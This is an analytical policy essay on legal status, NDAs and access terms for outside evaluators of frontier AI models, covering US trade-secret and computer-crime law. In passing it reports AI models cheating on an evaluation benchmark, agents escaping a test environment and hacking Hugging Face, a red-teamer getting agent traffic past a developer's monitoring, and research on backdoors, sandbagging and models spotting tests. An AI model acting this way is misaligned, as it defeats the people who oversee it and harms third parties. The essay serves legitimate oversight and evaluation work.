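# Sworn or accredited status for outside evaluators of frontier AI models

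## Outside access to unreleased models and what a legal status would add

Outside evaluators of frontier AI are people and organisations that test a developer's models, or examine its safety practices, without working for the developer. Many of the models they test have not yet been released to the public. Today the developer chooses its evaluators and sets by contract what they may see. A sworn or accredited status would shift part of that choice to a public body, which would vouch for an evaluator's competence, place the evaluator under a statutory duty of secrecy backed by a criminal penalty, or both. The hope is that developers would show more to evaluators bound by law, or that legislators would feel able to require them to. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what evaluators need to see and which of a developer's possible losses a legal duty can prevent.

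### What outside evaluators do

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes four common kinds of assessment. Evaluators may look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. They may study a model's propensities, meaning whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or pursues goals its developer never intended. They may attack the safeguards to see whether filters and refusals hold against someone determined to get round them. They may also measure "human uplift", which is how far the model would help a malicious person carry out a harmful task in real life.

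Developers also run these evaluations in-house, and they know their own systems better than any outsider can. But an independent evaluator has no launch date to meet, and a developer will find it harder to report only its most flattering results if someone else can repeat the tests.

An outside evaluator's findings depend on how much access the evaluator has. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API, an interface for sending in text and getting text back, with no view of the developer's live internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of running such a test just before launch. First, a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by trying to corrupt its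 successor. Second, many risks lie in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Third, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, one that works from inside the developer. But many others agree with its central point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies in which black-box testing under-detects risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny.

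In September 2026 leaders of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had started work on those terms. OpenAI followed in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. If he is right, the episode illustrates a weakness of voluntary access, since the company that offers it can also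 narrow it.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time to work on it, and combines the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Possession of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is a step beyond these levels.

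| Level | What the evaluator can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, with basic documentation | How much help does the model give with a cyberattack once its refusals are off? |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities behind its outputs, with fuller documentation | Does a little further training bring out a dangerous skill that prompting did not? |
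| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the model's internal states, with full internal test reports | Does the model contain a hidden backdoor, or underperform on purpose? |
| Copy of the weights | Run the model on the evaluator's own machines | Does a result hold up when the developer controls no part of the test? |

An example shows how the first two rows differ. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) and multiply these together to calculate how likely that exact answer is, without having to sample it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluator chooses, can draw out behaviour that the model has learned but does not normally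 show, giving a firmer estimate of the worst the model could do.

White-box access lets evaluators see a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift if an input or a parameter changed. The standard example of its value is finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as a particular phrase, that make an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. A black-box tester can find the trigger only by happening to try it. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses, and Charnock and colleagues add that such flaws are very hard to find from outside even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. They also concede that the evidence comes from openly available models. As far as the public record showed in January 2026, no outside evaluator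 had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefit at the frontier was still a projection.

A developer can give an evaluator white-box access without handing over the model's weights. The evaluator inspects the internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, an arrangement that Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call "de facto white-box". A skilled evaluator might reconstruct some of the weights from what the interface returns, but the arrangement still seems to deliver nearly all the scientific benefit of having a copy. A copy would mainly add independence, because the evaluator would no longer have to trust that the developer's server is running the right model. In many cases a cryptographic fingerprint is an easier way to address this, since it can help show that nobody has swapped the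 model.

Charnock and colleagues place versions of a model without safeguards at the black-box level, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. But such a version will answer requests that the public product refuses, so for legal purposes it makes more sense to count it as deeper access, together with fine-tuning, activations and weights.

The time evaluators get matters as much as the depth of their access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which left little time to design a new test or rerun a failed one. More documents would be of little use to such an evaluator, because nobody would have time to read them. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, with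 existing technical and legal safeguards.

### What developers fear

Outside evaluators with more access also hold more that is worth stealing. With Google's support, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists in late 2025 and drew up seven categories of security risk. Google is itself a frontier developer, so any bias in the list is probably towards developers' concerns, though that is not a serious drawback here.

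Model theft is the best known of the seven. An adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by "distillation", which means asking the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers. In capability reconstruction, someone learns enough about the training data and techniques to build a similar model without the weights. Rivals can also gain knowledge this way, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to the next. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by planting a backdoor during fine-tuning. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around the model's safeguards without changing the model, and an evaluator whose job is to find jailbreaks will still know them after the work ends.

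The remaining categories concern how others could gain access through the evaluator. Someone may steal an evaluator's login (credential compromise), or an account may stay active after the work has ended (access persistence). A badly configured folder can cause accidental exposure without any adversary. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause harm, as a possible result of the other seven categories.

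They then rate each type of access against each risk. They rate reading a model's internals, including its weights, as high risk for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals is high risk for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and lingering access, and they consider it the riskiest type overall. Knowledge of the training data is high risk for reconstruction. Even plain querying is medium risk for theft, because distillation requires only queries.

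These ratings are expert judgements, presented as indicative, and most of the incidents behind them did not involve evaluators. The closest is the leak of LLaMA, a model whose files Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak a model, and they may well be right about those who work through an interface. The LLaMA case suggests that the risk is higher when outsiders hold the files themselves. Companies also disclose few incidents of any kind, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence either way.

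### Leaked weights and leaked findings

The right remedy for a leak depends on what gets out. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and make more copies of the file. The threat of prison may deter someone tempted to take the weights, but neither a court order nor punishment can undo the leak. The main remedy is technical and physical security that prevents evaluators from taking the file, and the law can only support it.

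Findings differ from other confidential material because evaluators are there to report them. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its evaluators are therefore meant to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Some of what they see ought to stay secret, at least for a while, because a test transcript might contain details about a pathogen or an unfixed flaw in the safeguards. But a blanket duty of silence would cover warnings that a model is unsafe as well as instructions for misusing it.

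The remedy for leaked findings is therefore a publication rule that sets what the evaluator must withhold, for how long, and with what exceptions. Tlaie and Farrell favour legal safeguards but insist that these should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which at least lets readers judge how far to trust a clean report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little consensus on how developers and evaluators should disclose results or act on them.

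Training methods fall somewhere between weights and findings. A developer can limit which training secrets an evaluator sees, but no interface can stop the evaluator from later sharing those secrets with a new employer. A personal and lasting duty of secrecy is therefore most useful for protecting methods.

Even so, a duty works only on people who have a choice to make. Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote evaluations from one to five on the attacker's capability and on how far the threat depends on someone's intention. An access key posted online by mistake scores one on both. A rogue contractor scores one for capability and five for intention, while espionage by a foreign state scores five on both. A criminal penalty directly addresses the threat from the contractor and may make a careless evaluator more careful, but it will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

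### How a statutory status works

The legal protections in use are mostly contractual. Hurel and colleagues divide their recommended controls into technical, procedural and contractual categories, and Charnock and colleagues list nondisclosure agreements (contracts not to reveal information), engagement letters and rules of engagement. A statutory status would have a different legal basis, and it is created in four steps.

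1. A public body appoints the person. It can first check the person's background, competence and conflicts of interest, and it can refuse. The developer may have a say, but the decision belongs to someone with no model to sell.
2. The person accepts by oath or signed declaration. This makes the duty personal, so that it follows the individual out of the evaluating organisation and into the next job, and it leaves little room to plead ignorance later.
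3. A statute imposes the duty of secrecy. The legislature defines the protected information, the permitted uses and the exceptions. The parties cannot bargain these terms away, and every appointed evaluator works under the same ones.
4. A penalty follows breach. A public prosecutor brings the case, where under a contract the developer would have to sue. The appointing body can also withdraw the status, which may worry a professional evaluator sooner than prison does.

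The US Census Bureau has long used this mechanism to let outside researchers work with confidential records about people and businesses. It grants them "Special Sworn Status". According to the Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026), they are then bound to secrecy for life and face the same penalties as its employees. Section 214 of the census statute, reproduced in the Bureau's *Title 13*, sets the maximum penalty for wrongful disclosure at a $5,000 fine, five years in prison, or both. The Bureau tells researchers that the fine can now reach $250,000, while the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) says only that a general law on fines may supersede the lower figure.

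The Census Bureau relies little on the oath. Applicants undergo a background investigation and fingerprinting, and approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks. Records stay on the Bureau's servers, and researchers view them from terminals without hard drives or internet access. No result may leave the room until the Bureau has cleared it. Disclosures that break the Bureau's procedures but not the law can bring a suspension, a one-year ban on new projects or a lifetime ban. The Bureau does not hand over its files even though unlawful disclosure can bring a prison sentence, which is a reason to doubt that an oath would persuade developers to hand over model weights.

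The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. First, the Census Bureau holds the records itself, so the same body administers the oath and grants access. An AI safety agency could swear in an evaluator, but the model would still belong to a private company, which might refuse access. Second, the census statute forbids any publication that identifies a particular business, whereas a useful evaluation names the developer and the model. A secrecy clause copied from the census statute would therefore prevent evaluators from publishing the reports that outside evaluation is meant to produce.

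### Accreditation, sworn status and a right of access

Proposals for an official status may involve any of three legal devices. With accreditation, a public body declares a person or organisation competent to do a defined kind of evaluation, and can withdraw that declaration. Sworn status puts a legal duty on the evaluator, with a penalty for breaching it. A right of access requires the developer to open its models or records.

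A law can create accreditation, a statutory duty of secrecy, or a right of access without creating the other two. Tlaie and Farrell recommend that national authorities certify or accredit evaluators. If a country did only that, its accredited evaluators would have a certificate but no statutory duty of secrecy and no right of access. The census model gives people sworn status without a right of access. The Census Bureau tells applicants that nobody has a "right" to appointment, and those it appoints see only the data for their approved project. A legislature could also order developers to admit an auditor and leave secrecy to private contract, but developers would then have a strong reason to read the order narrowly and show as little as they could.

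A scheme's label therefore reveals very little, and four questions are more informative. Does the scheme bind the individual evaluator, the organisation, or only the officials who receive the report? What duty does it impose, and does that duty treat weights and methods differently from findings? What is the penalty for a breach, and who can enforce it? Does the evaluator get access by right, only with the developer's consent, or not at all?

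## Nondisclosure agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators

Private evaluators test unreleased models under contracts that are usually built around a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that these contracts are written case by case and that the public rarely sees their terms. Much of what outsiders know comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which tends to explain the conditions of its work in footnotes to its reports.

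### Access, time and review before publication

METR relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, so it avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client. But it uses free credits to run the companies' models and still depends on their goodwill. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the developers' involvement, but this is possible only once a model is public.

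In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a version without the usual restrictions. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

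That right could reach well beyond trade secrets. METR's main test estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR therefore relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. If those scores were still confidential, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion. METR had also relied partly on information from OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An evaluator with little access of its own has to rely more on information from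 the developer, which brings more of its reasoning under the NDA.

Other engagements have had better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy. However, each company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so a fifth company could have joined and withdrawn without readers knowing. The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

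METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its findings. No NDA clause required this tact, so a better NDA would not remove the reason for it. An evaluator would have less reason to be tactful if it could count on access next year regardless of what it wrote this year.

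OpenAI took part in that pilot, but the pilot's terms did not carry over to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, when OpenAI again had a right of approval.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and could redact any non-public information except a high-level account of the scope and terms. Apollo Research may also give such an account of its own work at OpenAI. OpenAI did share over a thousand transcripts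 with the investigators, and it supplied a fuller set when they said the earlier one was incomplete, but they could not query the model involved. The Decoder reports that METR also wants incident investigators to be able to search training data, which would show how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

Evaluators have published criticism under these arrangements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report so that METR could comment on the redactions. This is good practice because readers who cannot see the redacted passages can still learn whether an independent reviewer thought the redactions were fair.

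### The clauses of an evaluation agreement

An evaluation agreement has to settle what the evaluator may examine, how it must handle what it learns, what it may publish, who bears the loss if something goes wrong, and what happens if a court demands the evaluator's files.

Developers and evaluators disagree most about the scope of access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, favours giving assessors only the minimum information necessary while protecting training data and model weights. How much is necessary depends on the assessment. An assessor who repeats the developer's own tests may need a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, while one who brings independent methods may need only a representative version and the existing documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes instead that evaluators get the same access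 as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the developer grant further requests unless it can state a specific reason to refuse.

METR's experience at Anthropic favours the wider rule. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is hard to see how anyone could have listed that knowledge in advance as part of the minimum necessary.

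Clauses on information handling typically cover company-managed devices, copies taken off site, and the storage and deletion of notes. Much of the protection then depends on the evaluator's own practices. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, background checks for new staff, and training in which a colleague asks them awkward questions. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see that model's outputs. Staff learn not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, because a listener could use this to work out by elimination which models they do have.

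Such precautions reduce the risk of a leak without removing it. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Each developer now has to check this itself, which wastes effort for both developers and assessors. Accreditation could replace many of these checks with one, and the Forum lists accreditation frameworks among the field's remaining needs.

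Publication review can let the developer check a draft for errors and secrets, approve or refuse the whole report, or withdraw before anything is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts only a narrow version of the first power as a long-term arrangement. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, with redaction reserved for material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is broad enough that it may well cover a failed safety test, so the limits will mean little unless someone other than the developer can decide disputes.

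A right to withdraw is worse, because a developer is most likely to use it when the findings are bad. Its defenders argue, plausibly, that it persuades nervous companies to take part. A compromise is to let the developer block publication of the findings but require both sides to disclose the assessment's existence, purpose and dates. Readers could then draw their own conclusions from the missing report.

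An evaluator may owe damages if it leaks confidential information, but it also needs legal protection for its work, since attacking a company's safeguards without permission can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. The usual protection is a "safe harbour", a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. A contractual safe harbour binds only the developer, so it cannot stop legal action by a prosecutor or by a third company whose systems the test accidentally reaches. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create safe harbours too, but only for auditors who follow established good practice.

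Courts can compel disclosure even when a contract forbids it. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company might fear the same for an evaluator's notes. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the AI company of such a demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment. A statute can give stronger protection, as US census law does by making the copies of census returns that businesses keep immune from legal process. Legislators should be slow to give AI evaluations the same immunity, because people harmed by a model might need the evaluator's report to prove their case.

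### Deeper access under private contract

Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the developer, have continued since the pilot at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to OpenAI for three weeks to test its monitoring of internal agents, and in October 2026 METR reported that the two had found several new vulnerabilities.

Files are easier to protect when evaluators work on site, because they can use the company's machines and take no copies home. It is harder to control what embedded evaluators remember, since they overhear conversations, see projects outside the review, and may learn things from engineers that no document would reveal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, vetting, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. It argues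 that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. This is a good argument, but it depends on enforcing the cooling-off period after the evaluator has left.

The paper takes many of its precedents from nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors work on site for long periods. In the US these inspectors represent the government, and the law requires companies to admit them. Embedded AI evaluators also work on site, but their access depends on a contract. Several US federal bills would mandate access. Until a similar measure passes, companies that admit evaluators take on legal and reputational risks that their more secretive competitors avoid.

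Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declines to act on a serious finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators go first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if those fail. It concedes that the last step may be hard to set up while assessments remain voluntary.

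Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal auditing system that would still use private auditors. Auditors would see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. Their access would depend on which of four "AI Assurance Levels" the audit aimed for. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

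Under the proposal, only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive NDA. If even that seemed too risky, an AI system might summarise or analyse the material so that no auditor saw it directly. This second option calls for caution because auditors who cannot see the originals cannot catch a bad summary. METR had to delegate much of its Hugging Face analysis to AI agents because of the volume of data, and described those agents as often unreliable.

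Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summarised or redacted audit report and giving the full one to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also want an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a body that could revoke accreditation and is modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US listed companies. Auditors' competence would thus be subject to public oversight, but their secrecy would still depend largely on contracts. Whether it should depends on how an NDA compares with a statutory duty of secrecy.

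### An NDA and a statutory duty compared

| | NDA | Statutory duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | The developer that signed it | A public prosecutor |
| What is the remedy? | Damages, or an injunction (a court order to stop) | A fine or prison, and loss of official status |
| Can the developer waive or tighten it? | It can waive its own rights, and tighten terms if the evaluator agrees | Only so far as the statute allows |
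| Does it bind individual staff? | Only those who sign personally | Everyone whom the public body appoints |
| Does it survive the evaluator's insolvency? | In law perhaps, but often with nobody worth suing | Yes, because each person owes it |

An NDA has some advantages over a criminal statute. A developer can seek an injunction to stop a disclosure before it happens, and a court can grant one on less proof than a criminal conviction needs. Prosecutors normally act only after the disclosure, and may decide that the case is too weak or too technical to bring. Developers would therefore want to keep their NDAs even if a statute existed, and the two can apply together.

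Careful drafting can also partly address the difficulty of holding individual staff liable for leaks. The European Central Bank, for example, has outside members of its inspection teams sign confidentiality agreements individually. If only the organisation signs, a developer can sue it for a leak but may have no contract with the person responsible, whose promises are usually to the employer. If the employer then becomes insolvent, the developer has to claim alongside other creditors, and a liquidator with few funds has little reason to pursue a former researcher over the leak.

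The most important difference for the public is the power to waive or tighten the terms. A developer can relax an NDA to let a report appear, as the four companies did for METR's pilot, or insist on stricter terms next time, and a small evaluator has little bargaining power to resist. A statute would end that bargaining, but if it allowed no waiver, an evaluator might commit a crime by publishing something the developer was happy to see published. A sensible statute would let the developer release its own commercial information and have a public body decide whether to release material that endangers others, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

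### A leak that nobody can pay for

Damages may cover only a small part of the loss when an evaluator breaches a nondisclosure agreement. Suppose a developer gives a small nonprofit a copy of a model's weights, which evaluators seldom receive today. The developer values the weights at $5 billion, and the nonprofit has $20 million in assets. A nonprofit employee with $500,000 in savings copies the file and posts it online.

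The breach is clear, and the developer wins in court. If it takes everything the nonprofit and the employee have, it recovers $20.5 million, or about 0.4 per cent of its $5 billion loss. Even a richer evaluator could cover little of that loss. METR raised commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026, which would cover 1.4 per cent if creditors could claim all of it. Insurance might add something, but liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and few insurers would write a $5 billion policy for a small nonprofit.

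Deterrence is also weaker when an employee is "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards. Once a judgment is large enough to ruin the employee, a larger one adds no deterrence. A statutory duty backed by prison would deter some people whom the NDA does not, because the threat of prison does not depend on the defendant's wealth. The gain is limited because US law already makes trade secret theft a crime.

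A conviction would not compensate the developer either, since any fine goes to the state. A developer that refused to hand over weights under an NDA would have much the same reason to refuse under a statute, unless it thought the criminal penalty made a leak far less likely.

### Secrecy and the reporting of danger

A more serious objection to NDAs is that they can keep information from the developer's regulator. A confidentiality clause can be broad enough to bar disclosure to anyone, including the government. An evaluator who discovers that a company has misdescribed its safeguards would then have to break the contract to tell the regulator. Even an ambiguous clause may keep a small nonprofit quiet, because it cannot afford to lose in court.

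A legislature can void NDA clauses that would stop evaluators from reporting concerns, and there are precedents. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids an agreement between a worker and an employer so far as it would prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure. The American wording would suit outside evaluators better. They do not work for the developer, so a law that covered only agreements between workers and employers would probably not apply to their NDAs with the developer.

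Voiding the nondisclosure clause would resolve the legal objection but not the practical one, because a developer could still set the scope of the evaluation so that the evaluator never saw the problem, or decline to invite the same evaluator again. METR softened or omitted some points even though no clause required it to.

A criminal duty of secrecy could deter warnings more than an NDA does. An evaluator might find that a model gives real help with building a biological weapon, and her client might release it anyway. If she broke an NDA to warn the public, the developer would have to decide whether to sue, knowing that a lawsuit would publicize the warning and that a court might refuse to enforce the contract on grounds of public policy. At worst, she and her employer would lose money. Under a criminal statute with no exception for reporting danger, most lawyers would advise her to say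 nothing, because she could go to prison and the decision to bring charges would rest with a prosecutor who need not care whether the case embarrassed the developer.

David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper and argued that the public interest justified it. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave him no such defence. The ruling shows that exceptions to a secrecy law have to be in the statute, because a court may decline to add them. It does not show that secrecy laws necessarily leave people with nowhere to take their concerns, since the judges pointed to officials Shayler could have approached instead.

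People also tend to be more cautious than a rule requires when breaking it has serious consequences. In its policy, METR already asks staff to avoid some sweeping statements about what AI companies can or cannot do, except in official communications. If a misjudged remark could lead to prosecution, evaluators would probably say less even about matters that were never secret.

A workable exception to these agreements would have to cover danger as well as illegality. In many places a company can release a hazardous model without breaking any law, so an exception limited to reporting crimes would not protect an evaluator who disclosed the danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a suitable threshold, a reasonably held concern about serious safety risks or wrongdoing. An evaluator with reasonable grounds should be protected even if the concern turns out to be wrong.

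The statute would also need to name a public authority that could receive the report securely and had the expertise to understand it. The evaluator should be able to report to that authority without the developer's permission and, if the danger is urgent, without first completing the company's internal procedures. She should also be free to consult a lawyer. The exception could cover test results, transcripts and internal documents that support the concern, but it need not cover the model's weights, since the authority could ask the developer for access to the model.

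The exception should do more than grant immunity from prosecution. It should override the NDA, so that the developer could not sue over a report that the statute permits, and it should forbid retaliation by either the developer or the evaluator's own employer. The body that grants accredited or sworn status should not be able to withdraw it because of a protected report. It is harder to prevent a developer from retaliating by never inviting the evaluator back, which may break no rule unless the law also limits the developer's control over who evaluates its models.

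The most contentious question is what happens if the authority does nothing. One option is to let the evaluator publish after a fixed period, say 30 days, but only the conclusion and how serious it is, without technical details that would help someone misuse the model. During that time the authority could ask a court to block particular passages, but would have to justify each one. Developers will object that this leaves a grave decision to individuals who may be mistaken, and it is difficult to define in advance which findings should qualify. But if evaluators had no way to reach the public, an authority that was slow, understaffed or too close to the industry could suppress a warning more effectively than any NDA.

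## US trade secret and computer crime law as a deterrent to leaking weights

An evaluator who sells a developer's model to a rival can already go to prison in the United States, even without having taken an oath. Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes people who break into computers. A sworn-status offence would be worth adding if prosecutors would otherwise lose important cases, or if it would make evaluators less likely to leak.

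### What a prosecutor must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences. One of them, 18 U.S.C. § 1832, covers ordinary commercial theft. The prosecutor must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable because it was secret and that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The weights of an unreleased model meet that definition. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret without permission. Finally, the defendant must have intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and must have either intended to injure the owner or known that the theft would do so.

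The same section of the U.S. Code also requires that the secret concern a product or service that a business uses, or means to use, in trade across state or national borders. Congress adopted this broader test in 2012, after an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken trading software from Goldman Sachs. The court held that the old wording did not cover the software because the bank used it internally and never sold it. Without the change, someone who stole a model that a company kept for its own researchers might have had a similar defence.

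To convict someone of economic espionage under Section 1831, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The benefit does not have to be economic, and the prosecutor does not have to prove intent to injure the owner. Both sections cover attempts and conspiracies, so the police can act before anyone takes a file.

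The CFAA protects computers and the information on them, whether or not that information is a trade secret. Its most relevant offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access".

| Offence | What the prosecutor must show | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and to injure the owner or knowledge of the injury | 10 years |
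| Economic espionage (section 1831) | Intent or knowledge that a foreign government will benefit | 15 years |
| Obtaining information from a computer (CFAA) | Intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage to a computer (CFAA) | Deliberate, unauthorised harm to data or a system | 10 years if the harm is serious |

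The fine for economic espionage can reach $5 million. For the other felonies the maximum is normally $250,000, although a general law on fines lets a court impose up to twice the offender's gain or twice the victim's loss. For a model worth billions, this would allow a fine that almost no individual could pay.

### Van Buren and the evaluator with a login

Outside evaluators rarely need to hack into a developer's systems, because the developer gives them a login. The usefulness of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) against them therefore depends on the phrase "exceeds authorized access", which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

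Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, accepted about $5,000 in an FBI sting to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database for his job, but his department forbade private searches, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. The Act defines exceeding authorised access as using one's access to obtain information that one is "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the circumstances of a search, which would make it a crime to search for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that "so" referred only to the method, which was using a computer the person is authorised to access. A person therefore exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, and his reason for looking is irrelevant. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. It was concerned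 that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a personal email from a work computer.

Suppose a developer lets an evaluator read a model's activations through an interface but keeps the weights in a folder that her login cannot open. If she borrows an engineer's password to open it, she violates the CFAA. But if the developer had given her access to the folder for a test and she copied the weights to sell them, she probably would not have violated the CFAA, because she was entitled to obtain them. The prosecutor would have to rely on trade secret law instead.

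The CFAA might not apply either if the evaluator used a model version without safeguards for a private project, because she would have obtained only the answers that her login entitled her to. She would still have broken her contract and, depending on the project, might have committed another crime.

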